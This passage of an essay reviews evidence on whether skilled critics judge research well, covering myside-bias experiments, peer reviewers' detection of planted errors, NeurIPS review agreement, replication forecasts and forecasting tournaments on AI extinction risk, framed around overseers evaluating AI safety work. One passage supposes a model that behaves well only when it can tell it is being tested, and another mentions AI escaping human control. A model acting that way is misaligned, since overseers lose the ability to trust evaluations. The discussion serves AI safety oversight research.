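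They weren't very good critics of "other people" either. They were only about 1.6 times as likely to reject a wrong argument as a correct one, so a rejection was weak evidence that the argument was wrong. Some may have been defending the answer they thought they had given. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* also points out that the people who noticed the trick tended to be better at the logic problems, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Perhaps those who remained weren't paying much attention. The experiment therefore provides the least evidence about careful reasoners, who are the people an overseer would want as critics.

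Trouche and colleagues explain their results with the argumentative theory of reasoning, which the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber set out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). Mercier and Sperber think that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge others' arguments, rather than to help individuals correct their intuitions, as is usually thought. If they are right, it makes sense for people to look mostly for arguments on their own side, and even to start with a weak one, since they can improve it after the listener points out what is wrong with it. Listeners need to be more demanding, or others will mislead them.

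Mercier and Sperber's (2019) theory also predicts that people put more effort into understanding someone they respect, but that for a given amount of effort, respect doesn't change their verdict on an argument. A competent audience finds a mathematical proof just as convincing when it comes from a scoundrel. In an experiment that gave people equally strong arguments from trusted and distrusted sources, the source didn't seem to affect their evaluations. This fits Davis's view that the value of a critical comment doesn't depend on who wrote it, at least when readers can check the comment themselves.

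One objection to the theory is that the experiments don't show why reasoning evolved. People may fail to check their own answers simply because they already believe them, whatever reasoning is for. Another objection is that the theory says people evaluate others' work well, but the students in the death penalty experiment did so unfairly. Trouche and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that people are careful with conclusions they reject and careless with ones they accept. But scrutiny would then still be uneven, so a single critic would miss flaws on the side they favor, and an overseer would need critics who disagree to find the flaws on both.

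### Are reflective people more often right?

People who reason better do seem more likely to be right, which we wouldn't expect if reasoning mostly served to defend existing opinions. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two large samples of Americans about 17 scientific and pseudoscientific claims that people regard as politically divisive. Better reasoners were generally more likely to accept the scientific view, and there was only weak evidence that they were more divided by party. In two further experiments, asking people to evaluate arguments about climate change in a partisan way didn't make the better reasoners more polarised.

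Basic scientific knowledge was the most consistent predictor of what people believed, ahead of politics and reasoning ability, which is encouraging for critics who know their field. But people can be right about established questions just by trusting scientists, and someone reviewing a new result about an AI model has no scientific consensus to rely on.

### Bias or prior knowledge?

Rating an unwelcome study lower can also be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a tool for monitoring AI models works, and thinks a new study of it has an 80% chance of being sound. Assume that a sound study always gets the right answer and an unsound one is right half the time. The reviewer should then be 88% sure that the study is sound if it finds that the tool works, but only 44% sure if it finds that the tool doesn't.

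This reviewer has no bias, yet rates the unwelcome study much lower, as the Stanford students did. The unwelcome result should still lower the reviewer's confidence in the tool from 90% to 50%. Researchers can therefore look for bias by checking whether people's beliefs move in the direction of the evidence, as Guess and Coppock did, instead of only asking how good they think the evidence is.

Another approach is to ask people what the data show instead of what is true. Kahan and colleagues asked participants what a table showed because knowing a lot about gun laws shouldn't affect how anyone reads it. But 59% of participants got the answer wrong, and people who can't work out a table may fall back on what they already believe, even without political loyalty.

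Researchers can also measure prior beliefs separately, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand did in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021). They pointed out that Democrats and Republicans usually differ both in what they believe about an issue and in which side they want to win, and that most earlier experiments had not separated the two. In three studies that statistically controlled for prior beliefs, political identity still affected people's reasoning, but no more among sophisticated thinkers than among others. Sophisticated thinkers did rely more on their prior beliefs, which could explain why they had looked more partisan in earlier work. Stagnaro and colleagues also found separate effects of identity (about 8 percentage points) and prior beliefs (about 6), but numeracy changed neither.

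This method can overstate or understate political bias. A few survey questions won't capture everything people know, so some of what looks like political bias may come from knowledge the researchers didn't measure. But people may also hold their prior beliefs because they have spent years judging one side's evidence too harshly. Holding those beliefs constant would then hide the bias.

### What this predicts for expert critics

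Almost all of these participants were students or members of the public, not professional reviewers. An expert in AI safety knows much more about the subject, so their prior beliefs deserve more weight. It is also harder for others to tell whether an expert dislikes a study because they know better or because they don't want its findings to be true.

Skill at finding flaws should therefore lead to good judgement most reliably when the critic has no stake in the answer. Numeracy clearly helped people judge the skin cream, which nobody had strong feelings about. AI safety reviewers often have a stake. They may work for the developer, have publicly predicted that its models would be dangerous, or have friends who would be disappointed by one of the answers. Being intelligent and wanting to be accurate probably won't remove this bias, although clear instructions and easily readable data may reduce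 it.

It should also help if critics find out whether they were right, though this is more of a guess, because these experiments didn't train people with feedback over time. If people don't notice when their opinions affect their judgement, seeing their mistakes gives them a chance to notice. A reviewer can find out within minutes whether they were right about a bug in a test script, but may wait years to find out whether a model will deceive its users in some future situation, or never find out. Feedback on flaws alone might not be enough, since a reviewer could learn to find every planted error in a study they dislike and still check the ones they like carelessly.

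Researchers could test AI safety reviewers for myside bias by first recording their opinions of a model. They would then give every reviewer the same evaluation of it, but tell half that the model passed and half that it failed. If Klaczynski's results carry over, the best critics would find more real flaws in both versions, but would be just as biased towards the result they wanted as the other reviewers.

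## Do skilled reviewers know which research findings will hold up?

Professional reviewers are a closer match for AI safety's critics than students arguing about the death penalty. They miss most of the errors that experimenters plant in papers to test them. Groups of researchers asked to predict which published findings will replicate (give the same result when the study is repeated on new data) usually do better than chance, but there is only weak evidence that the people who know most about flawed research predict best.

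### Finding planted errors

In the *BMJ* trial mentioned earlier, reviewers found on average three or fewer of nine major errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*) disguised three published papers about ways of organising clinical work and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. All 607 reviewers received the first paper. One group then attended a day of training, another received a self-taught package, and a third got neither. The researchers sent out the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

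Training helped a little, and the self-taught package seemed to work at least as well as the day of teaching:

| | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, no training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Major errors found, self-taught | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejection, no training | 76% | 74% |
| Recommended rejection, self-taught | 92% | 91% |

By the third paper, the difference in errors found was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' earlier scores and the number of comparisons, but the difference in rejections was as large as before. So the training may have made reviewers harsher for longer than it made them better at finding errors.

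All three papers in the trial were bad enough to deserve rejection, so a reviewer who rejected every paper without reading it would have been right all three times. Because the trial included no sound papers, it can't show how often the trained reviewers would have rejected good work or raised false alarms.

Reviewers who correctly rejected a paper found more errors. In Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, over 60% of those who rejected a paper had noticed that its method of assigning participants to groups was biased, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it. This could mean that finding flaws leads to better verdicts, that some reviewers are harsher than others, or that people who have decided to reject a paper write down more reasons.

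Counting the errors reviewers find can also underrate good judges. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. This is sensible if they only have to give a verdict, but it lowers their score on a test of planted errors.

Some reviewers seem to be better than others, or at least more careful. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good and all the errors equally easy to find, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. Comparing the variances (the squares of these standard deviations) suggests that about half of the variation was luck. An overseer trying to identify the best critics would therefore need to test them on several papers.

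Many reviewers can't tell when a paper's conclusion is unsupported, which makes it more serious that they miss individual errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an earlier study in which researchers sent reviewers a made-up manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68% did not realise that its results did not support its conclusions.

There is little other evidence on whether training helps. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of a 2023 review of medical and other research, covers ten trials and concludes that training may make little or no difference to the quality of reviews. It reports a slight improvement in finding errors, from 2.7 to 3.25 out of nine, but this comes from a single trial of 418 reviewers. The figures match those for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial, so this is almost certainly the same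 evidence.

Telling reviewers what to look for may work better than teaching them to be critical in general. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test of 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each used an online checklist to judge whether one manuscript had reported nine important items properly. On average, they classified 6.39 of the nine correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. Unlike a count of planted errors, this score drops when a reviewer calls a properly reported item inadequate. But judging whether a paper reports its methods fully is much easier than judging whether its conclusion is true.

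What a study finds also affects how many errors reviewers see in it. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (European Association of Science Editors, 2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main result was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the positive version's methods higher, although the methods were the same. Most of these reviewers presumably cared less about the answer than people care about the death penalty, yet their scrutiny was still uneven.

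### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested whether its reviewers agree by giving about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. If skill at critique reliably produced sound verdicts, two competent committees should usually agree.

The two committees in 2021 agreed more than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If both had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as in 2014. They agreed even less on the best work. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only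 three papers were on both lists.

Very few of these disagreements were about fatal flaws. The organisers had decided to accept any paper that either committee wanted, unless somebody had found a fatal flaw in it. They rejected four papers for this reason, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The nearly 200 other disagreements must mostly have been about how much the paper's weaknesses mattered, or how new and interesting the work was. So these reviewers may have been better at judging whether a paper's evidence supports its claims than the 23% suggests.

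The organisers of the 2014 experiment later tried to measure how much of a reviewer's score is personal opinion. In Cortes and Lawrence (2021), *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, each score has three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general harshness or generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

With each reviewer's general harshness removed, the part of a score that reviewers shared varied by almost exactly the same amount as the part that was personal to each reviewer. So about half of the remaining variation in papers' scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

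Cortes and Lawrence warn that agreement wouldn't prove the committees right. Two committees that accepted papers based on the number of references in each would agree perfectly and still choose badly. To see whether the reviewers had chosen well, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited each paper in the following seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, higher-scoring papers did get more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

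That asymmetry would be useful to an overseer who mainly wants critics to catch bad safety cases, but the evidence for it is limited. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation with citations. Citations also measure influence rather than truth, and a false claim can be very influential.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

Replications provide a better test of judgement, because a forecast of the result can be right or wrong. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, came closest to testing both knowledge of research flaws and object-level judgement in the same people. They brought 25 participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, to a two-day workshop in Rotterdam. Each participant estimated the probability that each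 of 25 published claims in social and behavioural science had replicated. A claim counted as replicated if the new study found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original.

The participants worked in groups of five and followed a procedure called the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a form of structured elicitation, meaning a fixed procedure for collecting people's judgements:

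1. Each person reads the claim, its main statistics and as much of the paper as they like, without talking to the others.
2. Each person privately gives the lowest plausible probability of replication, the highest plausible one and a best estimate, and writes down their reasons.
3. The group sees everyone's estimates and reasons without names attached, and discusses them for about 15 minutes.
4. Each person privately gives a second set of estimates.
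5. The researchers average the second estimates, so nobody has to agree to a group verdict.

Asking for the low and high figures first is meant to make people less overconfident. Keeping the initial estimates private stops the group from following whoever speaks first or most forcefully.

The 25 participants' average estimate was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). Discussion improved 254 individual estimates, worsened 121 and left 250 unchanged. Overall, 20 of the 25 participants became more accurate, and the average Brier score fell by 0.03.

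Before the workshop, participants took a 22-question quiz. Twelve questions were about statistics. One asked whether a p-value gives the probability that a repeat of the experiment would get a significant result. (The correct answer is no, because a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.) The other ten tested knowledge of meta-research (research on how research is done), such as how often published findings had replicated in earlier projects. Wintle and colleagues expected people with higher quiz scores to make better forecasts.

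The table gives the correlations between quiz scores and Brier scores. A negative number means that people who knew more made smaller errors.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole quiz | −0.34 | −0.46 |
| Statistics questions | −0.36 | −0.52 |
| Meta-research questions | −0.19 | −0.24 |

Only the correlations of −0.46 and −0.52 were statistically significant. The effect was also modest. Each extra correct answer was associated with a Brier score about 0.006 lower after discussion, so it would take about five more correct answers to match the average participant's gain from group discussion.

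The correlation of −0.34 is consistent with anything from a strong link to almost none, because with 25 people the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.65 to slightly above zero. Even if it really was about −0.34, a study of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three. Luck in both the quiz and the forecasts would also have made any real link look weaker.

Knowing statistics may be more useful than knowing meta-research for predicting which findings will replicate, but the difference between the two parts of the quiz could be due to chance. Wintle and colleagues suggest that statistics might help more because a person can apply statistical reasoning to any claim, while knowing that about half of findings replicate doesn't help anyone tell which half.

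The usual signs of expertise were even worse predictors of accuracy. Wintle and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and education, number of publications or research experience. They report the same for training, although people who had taken more courses in statistics or research methods made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.40). People who had preregistered a study, or published their plan for it in advance, also made smaller errors. But the researchers tested many characteristics, so one or two would probably look important by chance.

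The quiz also didn't ask anyone to find a flaw in a paper. Knowing what a p-value means should help a critic, but some people who know this will still miss obvious problems. A more direct test would have given the same 25 people papers with planted errors.

### When a correct objection predicts nothing

The written reasons show how participants used criticism in their forecasts. The researchers sorted the reasons into types, such as sample size or the plausibility of the claim. People who gave more types of reason were somewhat more accurate, though nobody checked whether the reasons were good. More accurate people were also more likely to mention effect size and the reputation of the field, the journal or the authors.

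One participant wrote that research on priming, which looks at how subtle cues affect behaviour, was "particularly suspect". That is a starting probability based on the field's reputation rather than a flaw in a particular study, so a reviewer could check every line of a paper without finding it. Participants could easily notice the size of an effect, but they had to judge what it meant. Some trusted a claim because its effect was large, while others thought the effect was too large to be real.

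In one group discussion, most participants criticised a study's methods. After listening to them, one participant became more confident that the study would replicate, because the replication would use the same methods, so "I don't think these arguments speak against a successful replication". The others may have been completely right about the methods, but they had not asked whether the problems would make the replication's result differ from the original.

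Some flaws make a study likely to give a different result when it is repeated. A result from a small sample may have been luck, which usually doesn't repeat. The same goes for a result that researchers found by running many analyses and publishing the one that worked. But a questionnaire that is meant to measure honesty and actually measures politeness will probably measure politeness again, so the repeat can give the same result. A reviewer who predicts failure for both kinds of flaw will make bad forecasts even when the flaws are real.

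### Experienced judges and beginners

If practice at judging research improves forecasts, experienced researchers should forecast better than students. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, with 98 experienced participants and 88 undergraduates. The experienced group were mainly graduate students and early-career researchers, whom journals often ask to review papers. They averaged 11.9 out of 22 on a knowledge quiz, compared with 6.6 for the undergraduates.

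Both groups followed the IDEA protocol online, and between them they judged 100 claims from papers about the social side of the pandemic. Other researchers then repeated some of the studies, and 29 of these replications were large enough to use. After discussion, experienced participants correctly classified 61% of the claims tested in those 29 replications, and beginners correctly classified 69%.

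Marcoci and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. Experienced participants and beginners were practically equal in how close their estimates came to the outcomes, scoring 0.57 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Beginners had a larger share of estimates on the correct side of 50%, by eight percentage points. That lead was barely statistically significant, and it stopped being significant when the researchers applied a stricter standard that left 24 replications.

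The beginners' advantage probably came from optimism rather than from knowledge that the experienced participants lacked. Of the 29 claims, 19 replicated, so predicting success every time would have been right for about 66% of them. Beginners were generally more optimistic across all 100 claims, which helps when most findings replicate but would have hurt them in a field where most fail. The experienced group's forecasts correlated slightly more with the outcomes (0.25, against 0.18), which hints that they were better at telling which findings would replicate, but neither correlation was reliably above zero.

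Quiz scores didn't predict who classified claims correctly either, with a correlation of 0.08 before discussion and −0.01 after it. This is only weak evidence against the link in Wintle's study. Although there were seven times as many people as in that study and they varied much more in what they knew, each had judged only about three claims that researchers later tried to replicate, which is far too few to measure forecasting skill. Wintle's team had chosen 25 claims because their earlier work suggested that Brier scores were unstable with fewer than 20.

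A simple rule that involves no criticism of the papers did at least as well as forecasters who could raise any objection they liked. A separate team ran a prediction market on the same claims, in which participants traded contracts that paid out depending on whether a claim replicated. The team set each starting price using only the p-value in the original paper, with claims starting above 50% if the p-value was 0.001 or lower and below 50% otherwise. The starting prices were right for 76% of the claims, and the prices after trading were right for 69%. The gap is only two claims out of 29, so trading may not have made the prices less accurate.

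### Laypeople and cancer experts

People with no research training can also predict replications to some extent, apparently by using common sense about human behaviour. In Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged 27 well-known findings. Those who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time. Those who were also told how strong the original evidence was, with a plain explanation such as "moderate evidence", were right 67% of the time.

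Common sense is less helpful for predicting whether mouse experiments will replicate. Marcoci and colleagues also describe a study in which cancer researchers predicted the results of five replications of such experiments. The researchers were chosen because they had published similar work, and they had an average of about 90 papers each. None of the five experiments replicated, and the researchers' predictions were correct only 30% of the time.

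Five experiments from one field are too few to prove that cancer experts are bad judges. All five turned out the same way, so anyone who was too optimistic about the field in general would have got most of them wrong. That mistake still matters, because a forecast needs a realistic starting probability, and these experts may rarely have seen anyone check how often such experiments fail. AI safety reviewers have the same problem when they judge a type of test whose results nobody has yet compared with how models behave in use.

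Forecasters who do better are often too optimistic as well. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict whether classic experiments in social psychology and decision making would replicate. Prediction markets implied that 70% would replicate and a survey implied 65%, but only 57% did. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, so the traders could partly tell which findings would replicate.

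### The SCORE programme

The largest test of such forecasts is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its researchers collected predictions about thousands of published claims in fields from economics to education. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that human forecasts, collected by two methods, were right 76% and 78% of the time "by best performing metric", while none of three automated methods was consistently effective.

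The published accuracies of 76% and 78% are less impressive than they look, because each is the best result from several ways of combining people's estimates. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, collected forecasts for 3,000 papers but could check them against only 37 replications. Depending on how the estimates were combined, prediction markets and surveys were right 68% to 76% of the time (median 73%), and groups using the IDEA protocol were right 59% to 78% of the time (median 68%). *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the data from the groups, lists 38 ways of combining their estimates, and the best of 38 will usually look more accurate than it is.

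A score of 73% on 37 replications has a margin of error of plus or minus about 14 percentage points, so we can't conclude from it that either markets or discussion groups are better.

The forecasts seem to contain real information. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, both methods typically gave the higher probability to the one that replicated about 76% of the time. This measures discrimination, so forecasters can't do well just by being optimistic or pessimistic about every finding.

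The results so far are hard to compare directly:

| Who made the forecasts | Replications | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology researchers in Rotterdam, averaged | 25 | 84% |
| Experienced researchers, COVID-19 claims | 29 | 61% |
| Undergraduates, COVID-19 claims | 29 | 69% |
| Laypeople, short description only | 27 | 59% |
| Laypeople, told the strength of the evidence | 27 | 67% |
| Cancer researchers | 5 | 30% |
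| SCORE markets and surveys, median | 37 | 73% |
| SCORE discussion groups, median | 37 | 68% |

The 84% in the first row comes from averaging 25 people's forecasts, which cancels out many individual mistakes, while the 61% and 69% are for people judged one at a time. The findings also differed in how hard they were to predict, so the table can't be used to rank the forecasters.

The evidence suggests that a group of careful people can do better than guessing but will often be wrong. An overseer deciding whether to accept a safety case would want more evidence than one forecast from such a group.

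### What a replication can tell us

All of these studies use replication as the measure of whether a finding is right, but it is only an approximate one. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), SCORE researchers repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, and 151 (55%) replicated. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect as big as the original. But the Center for Open Science reports that the effects in the replications were, on average, less than half the size of the original ones, so some small but real effects may have been counted as failures.

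Exaggerated effects could also count as successful replications. A critic who says that an effect is real but only half as large as reported may be exactly right, yet would get no credit under a pass-or-fail test of replication.

A finding can also fail a retest because the world has changed. Marcoci and colleagues point out that it is hard to retest how politics affected social distancing in early 2020, since people were behaving differently by the time anyone could repeat the study. A forecaster who was right about the original claim might then get a bad score.

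Besides replication, SCORE measured reproducibility, which means getting the same result by running the same analysis on the same data, and robustness, which means getting a similar result from other reasonable analyses of the same data. In Abatayo and colleagues (2026), *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, the correlations between the three measures were only 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Claims that did well on one measure therefore didn't consistently do well on the others, as they should if good research were good in all three respects. One of the correlations is probably misleading, because the researchers chose which claims to test for robustness partly by whether those claims had already reproduced. Human and machine forecasts of replication had a median correlation of 0.23 with actual replication.

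A reviewer who correctly says that a result depends on how the data are analysed has therefore not given much reason to expect a replication to fail. The reviewer may be excellent at finding unsound analyses and still be poor at predicting what new data will show. Someone testing critics would have to decide which ability to measure before choosing a test.

AI safety researchers could improve on these studies by using experiments that are quicker to repeat. Repeating a psychology experiment can take months and hundreds of volunteers, but a laboratory can often rerun a test of an AI model with new prompts in a day. Researchers could ask reviewers to find errors planted in some reports, then have the same reviewers predict the results of a hundred reruns. They would also need to compare the predictions with how models behave in real use, because a model that behaves well only when it can tell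 it is being tested could pass every rerun and still behave badly in real use.

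## Are accurate forecasters good critics?

In most of the replication studies, people judged fewer than 40 findings. In forecasting tournaments, the same people answer a hundred or more questions, which is enough to find out who judges well. The traits measured in these tournaments that most resemble critique skill predict accuracy only weakly. This evidence is indirect, because participants weren't asked to find flaws in a paper. When accurate forecasters spent four months arguing with experts about whether AI will cause human extinction, neither side changed its mind much.

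### How a tournament works

In 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, invited five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project beat the others two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the project's volunteers, who answered an average of 121 questions each.

IARPA wrote questions with a deadline and a clear answer, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. Each forecaster gave a probability and could change it until the question closed. The organisers scored the forecasts and showed people their results. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared differences between forecast and result for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Someone who gave 75% to an event that happened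 would score 0.125. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53 on average, and the volunteers averaged 0.30.

Some forecasters were reliably better than others. Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups' scores stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. Forecasters' scores had a reliability of 0.88, so about an eighth of the variation came from luck. By comparison, luck explained about half the variation in how many errors the *BMJ* reviewers found in one paper.

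After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. They were the original superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

### Which abilities go with accuracy

Before each year's forecasting, the volunteers took about two hours of tests. The table shows how the main measures correlated with Brier scores, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions each person chose. A negative correlation means that people who scored higher on that measure tended to make smaller forecasting errors.

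| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (finding patterns in shapes) | −0.23 |
| Cognitive reflection (rejecting an obvious but wrong answer) | −0.15 |
| Numeracy | −0.09 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Political knowledge, first and second year | −0.18, −0.20 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
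| Number of forecasts made per question | −0.49 |

Cognitive reflection is probably the closest to critique skill. In one question, people judge whether "roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals". It doesn't, even though the conclusion is true. A critic has to notice the same kind of gap between evidence and conclusion. Actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh evidence without favouring one's existing beliefs, should help a critic treat both sides fairly. But the test only measured how far people agreed with seven statements, and their answers may reflect their ideals more than how they think. Numeracy helps a critic check statistics, but the numeracy test was too easy to be much use, since at least 86% of people got each of its three questions right.

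Correcting for luck in the tests with the formula given earlier strengthens the correlation to about −0.22 for cognitive reflection and to only −0.13 for open-mindedness. The volunteers also had a narrow range of ability. Their average cognitive reflection score was almost the same as MIT students', so the correlations could be stronger among people in general. But an overseer choosing between AI safety reviewers would probably face a similarly narrow range.

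Fluid intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together explained only about 10% of the differences in accuracy. Intelligence also seemed to matter less with practice, since the correlation for the pattern test weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50.

Frequent updating had the strongest link with accuracy, but frequent updaters didn't necessarily have better judgement to begin with. Someone who revises a forecast the week before an election knows more than someone who made theirs in the spring. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts, the link with updating disappeared, while the other links remained strong. An overseer who asks a reviewer for only one opinion before a release won't benefit from later updates, but might if they keep asking after release.

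The researchers assigned training and teams at random, which makes it more likely that they caused the improvement. Team members learned to offer constructive critiques and expect high standards of proof, and they argued over each other's evidence online. This is the project's best sign that criticism improves forecasts. But teammates also shared news articles and had a group ranking to care about, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of criticism.

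Forecasters and critics also face different penalties for being wrong. The Brier score penalizes a missed event and a false alarm equally. Mellers and colleagues point out that real intelligence analysts warn more readily after being blamed for missing an attack, and less readily after being blamed for a false alarm. A safety reviewer whose employer would forgive ten false alarms but not one missed disaster has good reason to object often. Those objections could be useful even if they would score poorly as forecasts.

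### Reading other people's reasons

Forecasters' written explanations could show whether people who consider counterarguments and base rates (how often similar events have happened before) are more accurate, but the evidence is limited. The Good Judgment Project's training improved accuracy. It told people to start from comparable past cases and warned them against looking only for evidence that confirmed their views, but it also taught several other techniques, such as averaging multiple estimates, so we can't tell which part helped. The Rotterdam workshop doesn't settle the question either, because nobody checked the quality of participants' reasons.

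It is even less clear whether readers can tell accurate reasoning from persuasive reasoning. Discussion improved forecasts in Rotterdam, but this may not be because people recognised good arguments. They also saw each other's forecasts, and moving towards the group's average usually makes a forecast more accurate, even for someone who hasn't read the arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute offered cash prizes for good rationales in its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Its research director, Ezra Karger, discussed the tournament in an 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful. These votes measure what readers found convincing or informative, and would measure accuracy only if the most useful explanations also led to the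 best forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words, which Karger said was very hard to analyse quantitatively, so research assistants read the text and summarised the main arguments.

### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risk in general. It had four stages:

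1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to discuss their disagreements.
4. Each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Every participant forecast the chance of human extinction from several causes and answered a selection of short-run questions. Some outcomes would not be known until 2100, too late to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which people also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will forecast and earn more if those predictions are accurate.

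The final medians come from the Institute and Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, and the initial ones come from Karger. Extinction in the tournament meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI, first forecast | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI, final forecast | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, final forecast | 2.13% | 12% |

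The experts halved their estimate of extinction risk, but it was still 8 times the superforecasters' estimate, down from 12 times. The superforecasters moved slightly further away from the experts' view. Karger put little weight on the experts' change because they may have been reacting to news about AI safety rather than to the arguments. He described persuasion in the tournament as "largely a wash".

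The experts didn't give higher numbers for every risk, since both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Both also expected advanced AI this century, with median dates of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. Hadshar reports that, in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070, while experts put it at 6%. So most of the gap would remain even if both sides agreed that such AI was coming.

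Many of the arguments were objections to one step in the other side's case. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places, and that people would defend themselves. Those who were more worried replied that an AI might invent new weapons and would only need to succeed once. Each objection can be correct without showing whether the risk is nearer 0.4% or 3%.

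Criticism seems to have worked best when it added information. In some exchanges, one person pointed out a fact that the other had forgotten, and the other changed their forecast. Karger remembered a different exchange, in which an expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster answered that this was just one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they made no real progress. The superforecaster had a point, but rejecting Ord's estimate doesn't show what should replace it.

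### Why so few people changed their minds

If two people share all their evidence and trust each other's reasoning, their views should converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on questions that nobody would score for decades. They point out that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

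This would be myside bias in a group selected partly for good judgement. It fits the earlier experiments, in which skilled reasoners were about as biased as everyone else. But unusual long-run forecasts don't prove bias. Someone who thinks AI will improve gradually until it can escape human control would also expect a few fairly ordinary years and then disaster.

The tournament may also have been a poor place to change anyone's mind. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant said most people were tired by the time the two groups met. Another found other people's notes hasty and hard to follow, and often waited more than a week for a reply. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But poor discussion can't be the whole explanation, because Karger says a smaller group that later spent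 50 to 100 hours on the subject barely converged either.

The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the superforecasters had been discussing forecasts with each other for years. Members of each group may therefore have been less independent of one another than of the other group, so a group's size is a poor guide to how much evidence its views provide.

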